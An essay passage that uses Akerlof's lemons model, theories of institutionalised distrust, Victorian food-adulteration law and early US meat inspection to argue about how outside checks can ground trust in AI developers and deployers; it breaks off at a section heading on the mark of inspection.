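# Institutional distrust as a basis for trust in AI deployers, judged by the history of food-safety and consumer-protection regulation

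## Why buyers cannot check for themselves, and what institutional distrust means

Institutional distrust is a set of standing rules under which outsiders routinely check a producer, whatever anyone thinks of that producer. A health inspector who visits a restaurant kitchen need not suspect the cook, and the cook has no reason to take offence, because the inspector would have come anyway. Buyers of bread, milk or tea once had to judge for themselves whether a seller was cheating or poisoning them. Governments gradually took over part of that work with inspectors, labelling rules and laboratories, and later extended the approach to other consumer goods. Legislators now apply similar tools to the organisations that build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The history of food and consumer law is therefore relevant to whether routine checks can give people good reason to trust those organisations,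 and to when an individual's own caution is enough.

Institutional distrust here means distrust of producers that is built into the rules. Survey researchers who write about distrust and institutions usually mean low public confidence in parliaments, courts or the press. A citizen may fully trust a food inspectorate precisely because its staff accept no claim without checking it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and distrust

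Forst (2022), in *The Justification of Trust in Conflict*, treats trust as a four-place relation in which A trusts B, in context C, with regard to some matter D. A expects B to act well but cannot make sure of it, and D is important. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted on a University of Cambridge site, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of a patient who trusts a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

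Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a fact about B. In Forst's account, B is trustworthy if B is competent and sufficiently motivated to act in A's interest. That motive can be self-interest rather than goodwill. A dairy that keeps its milk clean only because it fears prosecution is trustworthy in this sense as long as the fear lasts.

People can trust those who don't deserve it, and Forst concludes that trust is good only when it is well founded. Misplaced trust may even reinforce itself. *The Dark Side of Institutional Trust*, a chapter on public confidence in institutions, points to research suggesting that highly trusted institutions face less monitoring. A policy that merely raised people's trust in a firm could therefore leave them worse off.

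Private distrust is an individual's own suspicion, which that person acts on by testing, avoiding or complaining. Institutional distrust is impersonal and does not rely on the individual to act. Its classic statement is David Hume's eighteenth-century maxim on constitutional design, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", which *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan, 1998) takes as a starting point. Hume was advising the people who write rules, which should work even if some politicians, or some dairymen, are dishonest. Rule-writers can follow this advice and still think that most of them are honest.

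### What a buyer can find out, and when

The usefulness of private distrust depends on what the buyer can learn. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, describes the classification that economists use. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which have qualities that the buyer cannot check before use and often cannot check afterwards.

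Food can have all of these qualities at once. A cook can see stones in rice before cooking it. The cook discovers water in the milk later, when trying to make yogurt. Lead in a sweet may harm a person over years, and that person will probably never connect the illness with the sweet or the shop that sold it.

According to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, producers have less reason to spend money on safety when customers cannot tell which food made them ill, because those customers cannot credit careful firms or blame careless ones. Firms still care about repeat sales, so the market supplies some safety, but generally less than would be best for society.

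### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out how this kind of ignorance affects a whole market, with the used-car trade as his example. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its present owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price *p*, up to 2, the owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth *p* or less to them, which puts the average quality on offer at *p*/2. A buyer values such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. That is always less than the price. Raising the price brings out better cars, but never enough of them, and no car sells at all. (Above a price of 2 every car is on offer, and the average one is worth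 only 1.5 to a buyer.)

Akerlof stresses that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it prevents, as well as what cheats take from their victims. In the model, that lost business is worth half a unit for every car.

In a hypothetical food market, half the food on sale is pure and half is adulterated. A unit of pure food is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 8 to make. A unit of adulterated food is worth 4 and costs 3. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer no more than the average value of 7. At that price, makers of pure food lose 1 on every unit and leave the market. Once buyers realise this, they offer at most 4, and only adulterated food still sells. Without any test, pure food would survive only if it made up at least two-thirds of the supply, because the average value would otherwise be less than the 8 it costs to make.

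If buyers act on their suspicion, they must pay 5 to test each purchase. The total gain from trading a unit of pure food is only 10 − 8 = 2, so the test costs more than the trade is worth. A buyer who spends 5 on a test can pay at most 5 for the food without losing money, but the food cost 8 to make, so even reasonable suspicion does not bring pure food back to the market.

Suppose instead that one laboratory tests a batch of five units for the same 5 and publishes the result, so that testing costs only 1 per unit. Certified pure food now costs 9 to bring to market and buyers will pay up to 10, so producers can sell it again. Makers of adulterated food have no reason to pay for a test they would fail, so they sell uncertified, for 4 at most. The outcomes compare as follows for every 100 units that producers could supply.

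| Arrangement | What sells | Total gain to buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see quality at no cost | 50 pure, 50 adulterated | 150 |
| Buyers cannot tell | 50 adulterated | 50 |
| Each buyer can test, at 5 per purchase | 50 adulterated | 50 |
| Shared test at 1 per unit, and buyers believe it | 50 pure, 50 adulterated | 100 |

The last row holds only if buyers trust the certificate enough. If they think a certified unit is pure with probability *b*, it is worth 10*b* + 4(1 − *b*) to them. That value must reach 9, so *b* must be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If buyers think the certificate is right only three times in four, the unit is worth 8.5 to them, and the market falls back to the second row.

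Corrupting the test can also be profitable. Certified food sells at 9, so a maker of adulterated food with a false certificate would clear 5 per unit after paying the test fee, compared with at most 1 without the certificate. Cheating therefore gains the maker at least 4 per unit, while an honest laboratory's entire fee is 1.

The example overstates how well buyers can judge for themselves, because it assumes that they, like Akerlof's buyers, know the average quality on offer and lower their bids when it drops. With a credence quality, they may never learn of the drop. In that case they keep paying 7 for food worth 4, the adulterator earns 4 on every unit, and the market looks healthy from the outside.

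### From brand names to public checks

According to Akerlof, sellers of good products can stand out through guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences. A brand lets dissatisfied customers retaliate by not buying it again. Akerlof observes that chain restaurants in the United States tend to be on highways between cities, where few customers are local and they have only the sign to judge by. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built a theory of how markets keep sellers honest around this threat of losing repeat customers.

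The threat works only on faults that customers discover. A US Federal Trade Commission report describes experiments in which sellers could not acquire a reputation for poor quality, and the market then consisted entirely of poor-quality products. The hope of repeat purchases was not enough to make sellers build a name for good quality, but a requirement of truthful advertising or labelling was enough. The result fits the lemons model well, but an experimenter can make truthfulness a rule of the game, whereas a government has to catch sellers who lie.

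Governments have three main tools for doing so. In an *inspection*, an official with legal powers examines a producer's premises, records or product. An inspector can enter a cannery uninvited and read its temperature log, which no shopper can do. Inspection can also find faults that tests on the finished product miss. If one in a thousand cans carries a toxin, a laboratory that opens sixty has about a 94% chance of finding nothing, and it ruins all sixty, while the temperature log may show the fault at once.

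A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to publish or report facts about a product, a test result or an incident. The seller in Akerlof's model already knows the quality of the car, so making the seller disclose it is cheaper than having someone else find out. But a dishonest seller will lie, so a disclosure duty does little unless someone can check the statements.

*Independent testing* is testing by someone who does not gain from the result. In the worked example, a seller could offer the laboratory several times its fee for a false certificate. A certificate from a tester whose income depends on pleasing sellers is therefore a poor basis for the 83 per cent belief that the market needs.

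In practice these tools are combined, and the state need not supply all of them. A separate USDA Economic Research Service report on food labels lists the services behind a label as standards, testing, certification and enforcement, and shows that private bodies and governments divide them in different ways.

When an official does the checking, buyers have to trust the official. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, counts food inspectors among the institutions that let strangers rely on one another, and then asks what keeps those institutions honest. The sociologist Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, is more pessimistic, arguing that every layer of guardians (auditors, licensing boards, insurers) adds another party that people have to trust and another opening for abuse. Shapiro worries that societies respond to failures of trust by extending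 still more of it. In the example, a second laboratory that checks the first is worth paying for only if buyers have better grounds for believing the second.

### How distrust could produce trust

Two social theorists have argued that checks of this kind can do more than keep a market from collapsing. Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, holds that people's trust in others and in institutions has three sources: their own estimate of how trustworthy the other party is, a general trustfulness that comes from upbringing, and their society's "culture of trust", meaning shared norms that encourage people to trust. Political measures can change culture more readily than the other two. Democratic organisation helps to create a culture of trust by making rules clear and stable and power transparent and accountable.

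Sztompka argues that democracies, paradoxically, breed trust by institutionalising distrust. Fixed-term elections are an example. They give voters a regular chance to remove a minister, whether or not anyone has shown that the minister is crooked, so people can risk giving ministers power between elections.

Sztompka adds that the effect is strongest when the safeguards are kept in reserve and the authorities use them sparingly, in response to significant breaches of trust. Taken literally, this conflicts with food inspection, which goes on every week whether or not anyone has committed a breach. Credence qualities add to the difficulty, because nobody will act on a breach they cannot see. The two can probably be reconciled by separating inspection from punishment. Officials have to inspect routinely to find hidden breaches, but prosecutions and closures can remain rare. A food-safety system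 would then meet Sztompka's condition if inspectors visited often and seldom needed to close anything. If they closed kitchens every day, they would be catching offenders but also giving diners good reason to avoid restaurants.

The theory also does not imply that trust rises wherever democracy spreads. In *Worrying about Trust*, Sztompka (2007) acknowledges that trust in rulers had been falling in both old and new democracies, which he calls a puzzle. He suggests that globalisation may be a cause, because it exposes people to distant forces that no working institution yet holds to account.

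The criminologist Braithwaite (1998) developed a related idea with regulators in mind, in a chapter called "Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust". In Braithwaite's view, distrust damages working relationships, but more trust creates more chances to abuse it. His solution is for a society to build distrust into its institutions deeply enough that its members can be generous with trust in their daily dealings. A shopper, for example, can trust the butcher because someone else has checked the scales.

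Braithwaite proposes that regulators arrange their responses in a pyramid. At the base, officials talk and persuade. If that fails, they move up to warnings and penalties, and at the top they can shut a business down. The threat of closure makes it safe to begin with trust. Braithwaite and Makkai tested part of this on Australian nursing homes. Compliance with care standards improved after inspections in which managers believed that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The finding supports starting with trust and escalating if a home abuses it. However, the finding relies on what managers believed, and inspectors may have shown most trust to homes that were already improving.

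Both theories have opponents. Some argue that checking erodes trust, while Simpson argues that the rule of law depends on a culture of trust and cannot replace it.

### Why the argument is stronger for AI

The buyer in the food example can choose not to buy. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people do not have even that choice with AI. Their argument is theoretical and includes no survey or experiment.

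In the standard account, a person comes to trust a technology by forming a belief about its ability and integrity, deciding whether to accept the risk, acting on that decision, and learning from what happens. Knowles and Richards find that an ordinary member of the public gets stuck at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to form the belief, and often don't know that an AI system is involved. Deciding whether to accept the risk is hard because much of what worries people is AI's effect on society, not on themselves. Often there is also no action to take, because the public, as Knowles and Richards put it, "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". For example, a loan applicant did not choose to use the algorithm with which the bank scores loans.

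Private distrust therefore puts no pressure on the firms. A shopper who distrusts a brand of sausage buys another, and its maker loses a sale, but a loan applicant who distrusts a scoring system was never its customer, so its seller loses nothing. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust will not correct the industry's behavior. In Akerlof's market, buyers' ignorance at least lowers the price, whereas here the people harmed have no part in setting it.

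Knowles and Richards argue that because people cannot assess each AI system separately, they trust or distrust the whole arrangement around AI, which the paper calls "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the rules that companies must follow and the resources for enforcing them, not to the companies themselves. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards say that such an arrangement needs shared signs that people can read (as a white coat marks a doctor), norms backed by sanctions, and somebody with the power to impose the sanctions. All of this has to be visible, and if rule-breakers go unpunished, people stop believing in the rules. Knowles and Richards therefore want authorities to announce it when they find a harmful system and take it out of use, and they think trust is damaged when more and more companies certify themselves.

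Knowles and Richards propose documentation that outside auditors can check. Other researchers have compared AI documentation to the nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use such labels. In their view, people need to know that someone with the right skills and the authority to act has checked the documentation. They also think that explaining to the public how a system works may backfire, because it implies that judging the system is the public's job.

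Knowles and Richards wrote in 2021, before chatbots became products that people choose by name and can drop for a rival. Their premise that people lack a shopper's power over AI is now less true of chatbot users, who have some of that power, at least over faults they notice. It still holds for people whom a bank, an employer or a public office assesses by algorithm. Knowles and Richards also assert, without testing it, that public distrust comes from missing regulation and has little to do with people's failure to understand the technology. If they are wrong, good enforcement might make AI safer without making people less wary.

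### Developers and deployers

The loan example involves two organisations, a developer and a deployer. A *developer* trains an AI model or builds an AI system. A *deployer* uses an AI system on or for other people. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applications is a developer, and an employer that uses the tool to rank its applicants is a deployer. Many large developers are also deployers. For example, a company may train a model and offer it to the public as a chatbot.

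Knowles and Richards show why checking an AI model does not settle whether the system that uses it is sound. They compare a model to a computer chip, a component whose maker can declare that it meets a specification. The declaration helps whoever builds the component into a larger system. It is of little use to the people that system affects, because a sound component can go into a bad system, and a flawed one can go into a system that makes up for the flaw. An employer whose staff know that a tool for ranking applicants is biased, and correct for the bias, may still treat applicants fairly. Another employer may use an accurate tool for a job it was never designed to assess.

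A miller can sell clean flour to a baker whose kitchen has rats, and a certificate from the mill does not protect the person who eats the bread. The baker also cannot see what the miller put in the flour. Similarly, a job applicant screened by an AI tool deals with the employer and may never learn who built the tool. Trust in a deployer therefore has to cover both its own conduct and its choice of supplier, even though the applicant cannot check either one.

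## Food adulteration in Victorian Britain and the creation of public analysts

In 1820 the London chemist Friedrich Accum published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*, a manual that British buyers could use to test their own food. Adulterating a food means mixing in something cheaper, or something that improves its looks, and selling the result under the ordinary name. The treatise covers bread, beer, wine, tea, pepper, pickles and much else. It describes how each trade adulterated its goods and gives only tests that people "unacquainted with chemical science" could carry out.

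One test is for magnesia, a household medicine. The buyer dilutes sulphuric acid with ten times its bulk of water and adds a little to some of the powder. If the powder dissolves completely and the liquid stays clear, the magnesia is pure. To check for lime, the buyer dissolves another portion in muriatic (hydrochloric) acid and adds a solution of ammonium carbonate, which makes any lime settle out.

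Probably few kitchens had sulphuric acid for testing food. Buyers also had to guess which adulterant to test for, since a test for alum does not rule out lead, and they had to pay for the food before testing it. Accum admitted that some fakes could "baffle the discrimination of the most experienced judges".

Changing shops did not help much either, because much of the fraud happened before the goods reached the shop. Specialist manufacturers sold bakers a product called "stuff", which was one part alum to three parts salt. A baker could also deny adding alum while knowingly buying flour that already contained it. Other sellers would have denied the fraud honestly, because they did not know about it. Accum knew of brandy merchants who bought a colouring called "flash" believing it was burnt sugar and isinglass, when it was sugar and extract of hot pepper.

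Even experts thought they had no reliable test for ground plant matter. In May 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Charles Wood, told the House of Commons that neither chemistry nor any other method could show with certainty whether a mixture contained chicory, a cheap root that grocers roasted and passed off as coffee.

### Hassall's analyses for The Lancet

Wood's statement provoked Arthur Hill Hassall, a physician and expert microscopist. Chicory keeps the cell structure of a root even after roasting and grinding, and coffee keeps that of a seed, so a trained observer can tell them apart under a microscope. Hassall read a paper on coffee to the Botanical Society of London that August, and within a fortnight he had an agreement with Thomas Wakley, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Under the terms described in *Arthur Hill Hassall, Physician & Sanitary Reformer* (Clayton, 1908),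 Hassall would analyse food from shops in and around London. The Lancet would print the results, including the names and addresses of shops that sold adulterated goods, and Wakley would bear the cost and the legal risk.

According to Clayton, Hassall was present at the purchases and carried out more than 2,300 of the nearly 2,500 analyses. Clayton admired Hassall and wanted to defend him against rival claims to the credit, so Clayton's figure may be too high. The analyses used a microscope to identify plant matter and chemical tests to detect salts and metals such as alum, copper and lead.

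The reports began in January 1851, and Hassall's *Food Adulterations* (1855) collected them. Of the 34 ground coffees in the first batch, 31 contained chicory. All 24 loaves in the first batch of bread contained alum, which makes poor flour look whiter. All 42 mustards were mixtures of mustard and wheat flour, coloured with turmeric. Of 28 samples of cayenne pepper, 24 were adulterated, and 13 of those contained red lead. Paying more did not protect buyers. Hassall wrote that genuine mustard was scarcely ever to be had at any price, and shops charged between sixpence and a shilling an ounce for both whole cinnamon and cassia, the bark they substituted for it.

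These batches were small and came largely from London, so they do not give a national rate. Still, all 42 mustards were adulterated. If Hassall had picked them at random, the chance of that result would have been less than one in twenty for any true rate of adulteration below 93 per cent.

Printing the names caused an uproar. A reviewer whom Clayton quotes wrote that "a gun suddenly fired into a rookery could not cause a greater commotion", and that many manufacturers and shopkeepers threatened to sue but all backed down.

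Two of Hassall's later coffee reports come close to an experiment on the effect of publicity. A new regulation had allowed shops to sell coffee mixed with chicory if they labelled it as a mixture, with a possible fine of £100 if they didn't. Hassall bought 34 samples, asking distinctly for coffee each time. Three were pure, 21 were labelled mixtures and ten were unlabelled mixtures. A few days later Hassall bought 34 more from the same shops. Nine were pure, 23 were labelled mixtures and two were unlabelled mixtures.

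Hassall attributed the change to the first report. But he had no comparison group of shops that had escaped attention, and the new fine may have been changing sellers' behaviour anyway. Most of the sellers had also not switched to pure coffee. They gave a labelled mixture to customers who asked for coffee, presumably hoping that the customers would not read the packet.

### The Bradford poisoning

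A House of Commons committee examined Hassall's findings in 1855 and concluded that adulteration was widespread, but Parliament passed no law for years. During that time, a mass poisoning in Bradford, in northern England, showed that suspicion did little to protect buyers.

Sugar was expensive, and sweet-makers commonly stretched it with a harmless white powder known as "daft". In October 1858 a pharmacy mistakenly supplied twelve pounds of arsenic trioxide instead of daft. Historic UK's *Dying for a Humbug, the Bradford Sweets Poisoning 1858* relates that the pharmacy had stored the arsenic alongside the daft without a proper label. James Appleton, a sweet-maker, mixed the arsenic with forty pounds of sugar and four pounds of gum to make peppermint lozenges. The work made him ill, but The Annual Register (transcript posted in 2020) records that he did not connect the illness with the lozenges.

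William Hardaker, a market trader, objected that the lozenges were not as white as usual, and the dealer, Neal, cut the price from 8d to 7½d a pound. Hardaker then bought forty pounds of them, saving 1s 8d. Each lozenge contained enough arsenic to kill two people. About twenty people died and more than 200 fell ill.

Padgett (2015) points out in *‘A Fatal Mistake’* that Neal offered the discount instead of finding out why the colour was odd. Suspicion lowered the price, as in Akerlof's lemons model, but the lozenges still went on sale. The police arrested the chemist, his assistant and the sweet-maker, but all three went free because the judge decided that the poisoning was an accident.

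### The Acts of 1860, 1872 and 1875

Parliament passed an Adulteration Act in 1860. Its main clause, as quoted that year by the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, made it an offence to sell food containing an injurious ingredient only if the ingredient was there "to the knowledge of such person". Selling adulterated food "as pure or unadulterated" was a separate offence, and the maximum penalty for either was £5. Nobody in Bradford had known about the arsenic, so the provision on injurious food would not have applied to anyone there.

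The Act also allowed, but did not require, local bodies to appoint public analysts, qualified people who would test food for the public. Shortly before the Bill became law, an anonymous writer in the Cornhill Magazine thought it would probably have no practical effect because appointments were optional. In London, much of the power to appoint belonged to the vestries, or parish councils, which were full of tradespeople. The City of London, Birmingham and several other towns did appoint analysts.

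Even in those places, no official had the power to collect samples. The analyst had to wait for a customer suspicious enough to pay between 2s 6d and 10s 6d for a test. The lowest fee would have bought four pounds of Hardaker's lozenges and the highest nearly seventeen. Under the Bill, the buyer also had to warn the seller and let him come along to the analyst. The Cornhill writer pictured a timid woman travelling ten or twenty miles beside the shopkeeper she was about to accuse. If she won, most of the benefit would go to the shop's other customers, who had paid nothing for the test.

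In 1872 Parliament gave inspectors the power to take samples and extended the law to drugs. The Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell, another London district, reported that the local board had engaged an analyst at ratepayers' expense, for £100 a year without fees, and made one of its sanitary inspectors the food inspector. But the law still depended on the word "adulterated", and expert witnesses could argue at length about its meaning where some mixing had become customary.

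The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* replaced that wording with a simpler rule. A seller could not, to the buyer's prejudice, supply food that was not "of the nature, substance, and quality" the buyer had asked for. The penalty was up to £20, and the prosecutor did not have to prove that the seller knew of the defect. A shopkeeper could avoid conviction by producing a written warranty from the supplier, provided he had no reason to doubt it and had sold the food as he bought it. Sellers of food that was injurious to health could still plead ignorance, but they now had to prove it and show that they could not have found out with reasonable diligence. Neal might have struggled to show this, because he had responded to a complaint about the colour by offering a discount.

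Local authorities appointed and paid the analysts. The Local Government Board, a central department, could order a reluctant authority to appoint one. Nobody who traded in food or drugs in a district could be its analyst. Private buyers could still have food tested for up to 10s 6d, while medical officers, inspectors and police constables took samples at the authority's expense. A shopkeeper who refused to sell to these officials risked a £10 penalty.

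The Act also guarded against bad analysts. The person taking a sample had to offer to divide it into three, leaving one part with the seller, keeping one for comparison and sending the last for analysis. If the case came to court, magistrates could send a sample to government chemists at Somerset House in London for a second opinion.

Officials soon did nearly all the sampling, at least in some places. The Medical Officer of Health for Hanover Square, in London, counted only five samples from private purchasers in a batch of 112, and four of the five were genuine.

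Scotland's High Court of Justiciary nearly undid the arrangement when it held that an official who bought food only to have it analysed was not "prejudiced" by the sale, so a sample of watered milk taken by an inspector could not lead to a conviction. Parliament removed that defence in the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act, 1879*. An Act of 1899, also in the Irish Statute Book, finally required every local food authority to appoint an analyst.

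### How much adulteration fell

By 1902 there were 231 public analysts. *Food Adulteration in 1902* (1903), an article in the journal The Hospital, gives the Local Government Board's figures for that year. The analysts tested 72,321 samples and found 6,281 of them (8.7 per cent) adulterated. The rate was 7.3 per cent for coffee, 5.1 per cent for mustard and 11.6 per cent for milk. In Hassall's early batches, the rate had been 91 per cent for coffee and 100 per cent for mustard, and 11 of his 26 milk samples (42 per cent) contained added water. Colwell's *Annual report for the year ending 25th March 1894* recorded chicory in three of 20 coffees from one London district, also far below Hassall's rate.

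The fall in coffee adulteration is smaller than it looks. Hassall counted a labelled mixture as adulterated if he had asked for coffee, whereas the 1875 Act generally excused harmless mixtures that carried a label. If only unlabelled mixtures count, Hassall's rate was 29 per cent when he first tested the labelling rule and 6 per cent a few days later, already close to the 1902 level. Milk is a fairer comparison, because a label did not excuse a seller who added water to increase the bulk, but there were only 26 samples.

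The way inspectors took samples could distort the official adulteration rates. Inspectors sometimes raised the rate by returning to shops that had already failed, but sellers who recognised an inspector could lower it by serving him from their best stock. According to *Food Adulteration* (1910), about 10 per cent of samples taken in Scotland in 1909 with the full legal formalities were adulterated, while 17 per cent of those that officials obtained informally fell below standard.

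The amount of testing also varied by district. Ninety-three districts tested fewer than one sample per thousand inhabitants in 1898, and 1902 was the first year since the 1875 Act in which every district reported at least one analysis. London tested about twice as many samples per head as the provinces and found more bad milk, at 15.6 per cent against roughly 10 per cent elsewhere. It is hard to tell from the totals alone whether London's milk was worse or its inspectors were better at finding bad milk.

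This pressure on lazy districts also made sampling less dependent on suspicion. Under the 1875 Act, officers were to send a sample to the analyst if they suspected an offence. By 1902 the Board was tracking how many samples each district took relative to its population and writing to those that took too few, whether or not anyone there suspected the local dairymen.

The Hospital described how dishonest dairymen moved from crudely watering milk to carefully skimming or diluting good milk until it only just met the official minimum. Such milk passed the test, so it is not counted in the 11.6 per cent. Fines were little deterrent, averaging about £2 8s. In Walsall a magistrate dismissed a case over milk with 7 per cent added water and called the prosecution paltry.

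So gross adulteration almost certainly became less common in the half-century after Hassall, but the figures cannot show how much it declined or how much of the decline was due to the analysts.

### Brands, cooperatives and large shops

Another explanation is that market forces reduced adulteration. Packaged brands, cooperative shops and retail chains all grew in the later nineteenth century. Brands and chains had repeat custom to protect. Customers owned the cooperatives that spread from Rochdale in Lancashire after 1844, so they had nothing to gain from adulterating the food sold there.

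A brand name was little guarantee of purity in the early 1850s. Hassall tested 29 packages, bottles and canisters of coffee, and 28 were adulterated. He found sulphuric acid in 21 of 28 vinegars from the principal manufacturers. Three loaves from the League Bread Company contained alum, as did all the other loaves he tested. Cocoa brands differed, but a shopper could not have seen the difference. All seven of J. S. Fry & Sons' preparations left a coloured ash, a sign of added earth. Cadbury Brothers' cocoa also contained coloured earth, while the cocoas of J. Epps and D. Dunn did not.

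Cooperatives had the right motives, but the tea and flour they had to buy from others could already be adulterated. Accum's brandy merchants had meant no harm either. Unlike an individual shopper, a large cooperative or chain could afford to test what it bought, and some of the improvement may well have come from such testing.

The figures for 1902 give the market explanation some support. Coffee and mustard, which manufacturers could sell in branded packets, had lower adulteration rates than milk, which was mostly sold loose, even though milk made up nearly five-twelfths of all the samples. If inspection alone had reduced adulteration, milk ought to have improved the most. But watering milk cost nothing and needed no skill, and many dairymen could probably treat fines of £2 8s as a business expense.

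In 1860 the Cornhill writer had proposed that shoppers insist on written warranties and that consumers form a private society to test food for its members for a small annual fee and publish the results. The society would have spread the cost of testing much as the public analysts later did, but it would have had no power to take samples from an unwilling shop or prosecute its owner. Parliament did take up warranties. Under the 1875 Act, a supplier who gave a false written warranty could be fined £20, and anyone who forged one could get two years' hard labour, so a careful shopkeeper had good reason to ask for one.

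Manufacturers also responded to exposure. Hassall had found copper, which keeps pickles green, in all sixteen pickles he tested for it. Clayton quotes a 1903 book that gives Hassall and a commercial firm together most of the credit for ending the use of copper vessels in pickle-making. By 1910 trade associations were themselves reporting suspect foods to the Board of Agriculture. Honest grocers lost sales to rivals who sold chicory as coffee, and by then they could complain to an official.

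## American meat inspection, from export bans to company-written safety plans

Federal meat inspection in the United States began because foreign governments banned American pork. Their stated reason was trichinosis, a disease people catch from small worms in pig muscle. *Dangerous Meat?* (Spiekermann, 2010) reports that Germany had recorded 8,500 cases and 513 deaths by 1880. German officials told people that thorough cooking kills the worms, but people kept eating raw ham and sausage. The authorities therefore had pork examined under microscopes, and by around 1880 about 25,000 inspectors were doing this work.

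Americans usually cooked their pork, and trichinosis killed fewer than five of them a year on average, so they saw the disease as a private risk that anyone could easily avoid. That view did not help exporters whose customers ate pork raw.

Italy, Hungary and Austria banned American pork in 1879. Germany followed in June 1880, exempting ham and bacon until 1883. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024), a critical history of the meat laws published in a free-market institute's journal.

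American newspapers called the bans protectionism. German inspectors had found the worms in 4 per cent of American pork products and in a similar share of German hogs. But they took infected German meat off the market, while nobody removed infected American pork before it was shipped. Newman objects that large parts of Germany had no compulsory inspection, so people there ate unexamined German pork while their government banned American pork. Spiekermann thinks the 1880 decree was mainly about health. Protectionism and concern for health probably both played a part.

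The bans applied to every American packer, including any whose pigs were free of worms, so no firm could escape them by improving its own meat. The packers needed a check that German officials would believe. Newman writes that the big Chicago packers hesitated to support federal inspection at first, because it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. By 1890 they wanted inspection, at public expense.

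Congress passed a law that year for inspecting export meat, but it did not cover inspection at slaughter, and the bans stayed. The Meat Inspection Act of March 1891 added inspection at slaughter and a microscopic examination for hogs. Kolko records in *The Triumph of Conservatism* that Germany, Denmark, France, Spain, Italy and Austria lifted their bans in 1891 and 1892. Spiekermann notes that American pressure on German sugar exports also helped.

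American shoppers got much less from the law. Packers could request inspection of meat they sold across state lines, but the law did not require it. Fifteen years later, Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, found that inspectors carefully searched pork for worms if it was going to Germany but not if it was going to Ohio, although many immigrants in America ate pork nearly raw.

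### The Jungle and the stockyards report

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, spent seven weeks around the Chicago stockyards in late 1904, collecting material for a novel about immigrant workers. In *The Jungle*, published as a book in February 1906, he described diseased and spoiled meat on its way to customers and wrote that Chicago's 163 federal inspectors had no authority over meat sold within the state. Sinclair had meant to show what industry did to its workers. He came upon the meat "entirely by chance", as he put it in a remark quoted in the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair*.

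The book was fiction, and Newman cites an interview in which Sinclair admitted visiting the packinghouses only three times. President Theodore Roosevelt had the Department of Agriculture investigate the charges. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry ran the inspections, so it was investigating its own work. The Bureau accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact", but its early findings worried Roosevelt enough that he sent two men with no connection to the Bureau, Labor Commissioner Charles Neill and social reformer James Reynolds.

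Reynolds and Neill spent two and a half weeks in Chicago and reported as fact only what they had verified themselves. They thought the inspectors on the killing floor did careful work. The problems arose after the carcass left that floor, because the law gave inspectors no power to follow it. Workers shovelled meat scraps from dirty wooden floors into chopping machines. A hog that had just been washed fell from its rail and slid partway into a men's privy, and two employees hung it up with the other carcasses without cleaning it. In one plant, a heap of dried-out scraps containing pigskin and bits of rope was about to be made into "potted ham".

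The cans then went out labeled as inspected under the Act of 1891, with the words "Quality guaranteed", though no inspector had seen the contents. At two plants, workers were washing the labels off old cans, heating the cans to freshen them, and preparing to relabel them with the government's name. In one case the stock was more than two years old. Shoppers who believed such a label were worse off than those who saw no label, because they had less reason to be careful.

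The packers answered, in a statement printed by The Houston Post (1906), that all their meat came from animals federal veterinarians had passed. Reynolds and Neill had not denied this. Newman considers the two men biased because they did not know the trade and sympathised with its critics. A packers' witness told Congress that the sight of blood had upset the men's "fine sensibilities". That reaction might explain some of their disgust at the aprons and wooden tables, but it does not explain the relabelled cans.

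### Who would pay the inspectors

Meat sales fell after the book appeared. James Wadsworth, a rancher who chaired the House agriculture committee, called it "most costly to my foreign trade". Newman reports that exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914 and blames the book, though many other things could have reduced exports over eight years. The large packers once again needed a seal that buyers would believe. Thomas Wilson, speaking for them, told Wadsworth's committee that he had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them".

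A bill by Senator Albert Beveridge would have made meatpackers pay for inspection. Roosevelt supported it and promised that the fee would never exceed 8 cents an animal. He told Congress that he would have preferred public funding, but that a future Congress could defeat the whole law by providing too little money, and could do so easily once the public had lost interest. Because the government would still have chosen the inspectors, the fee would not have made them dependent on the packers.

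Wadsworth and his allies rewrote the bill so that taxpayers paid, and the Senate gave way. The law set aside $3 million a year permanently, which partly addressed Roosevelt's worry, although a fixed sum does not grow with the number of animals. *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* (Farrington, 1908) reports spending of about $2.16 million for the year to June 1907 and some 53 million animals slaughtered under federal inspection in 1907, or about 4 cents an animal, half of Roosevelt's ceiling. The packers also won on a smaller point, as the final law did not require the date that Reynolds and Neill had wanted on every label.

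### The mark of inspection

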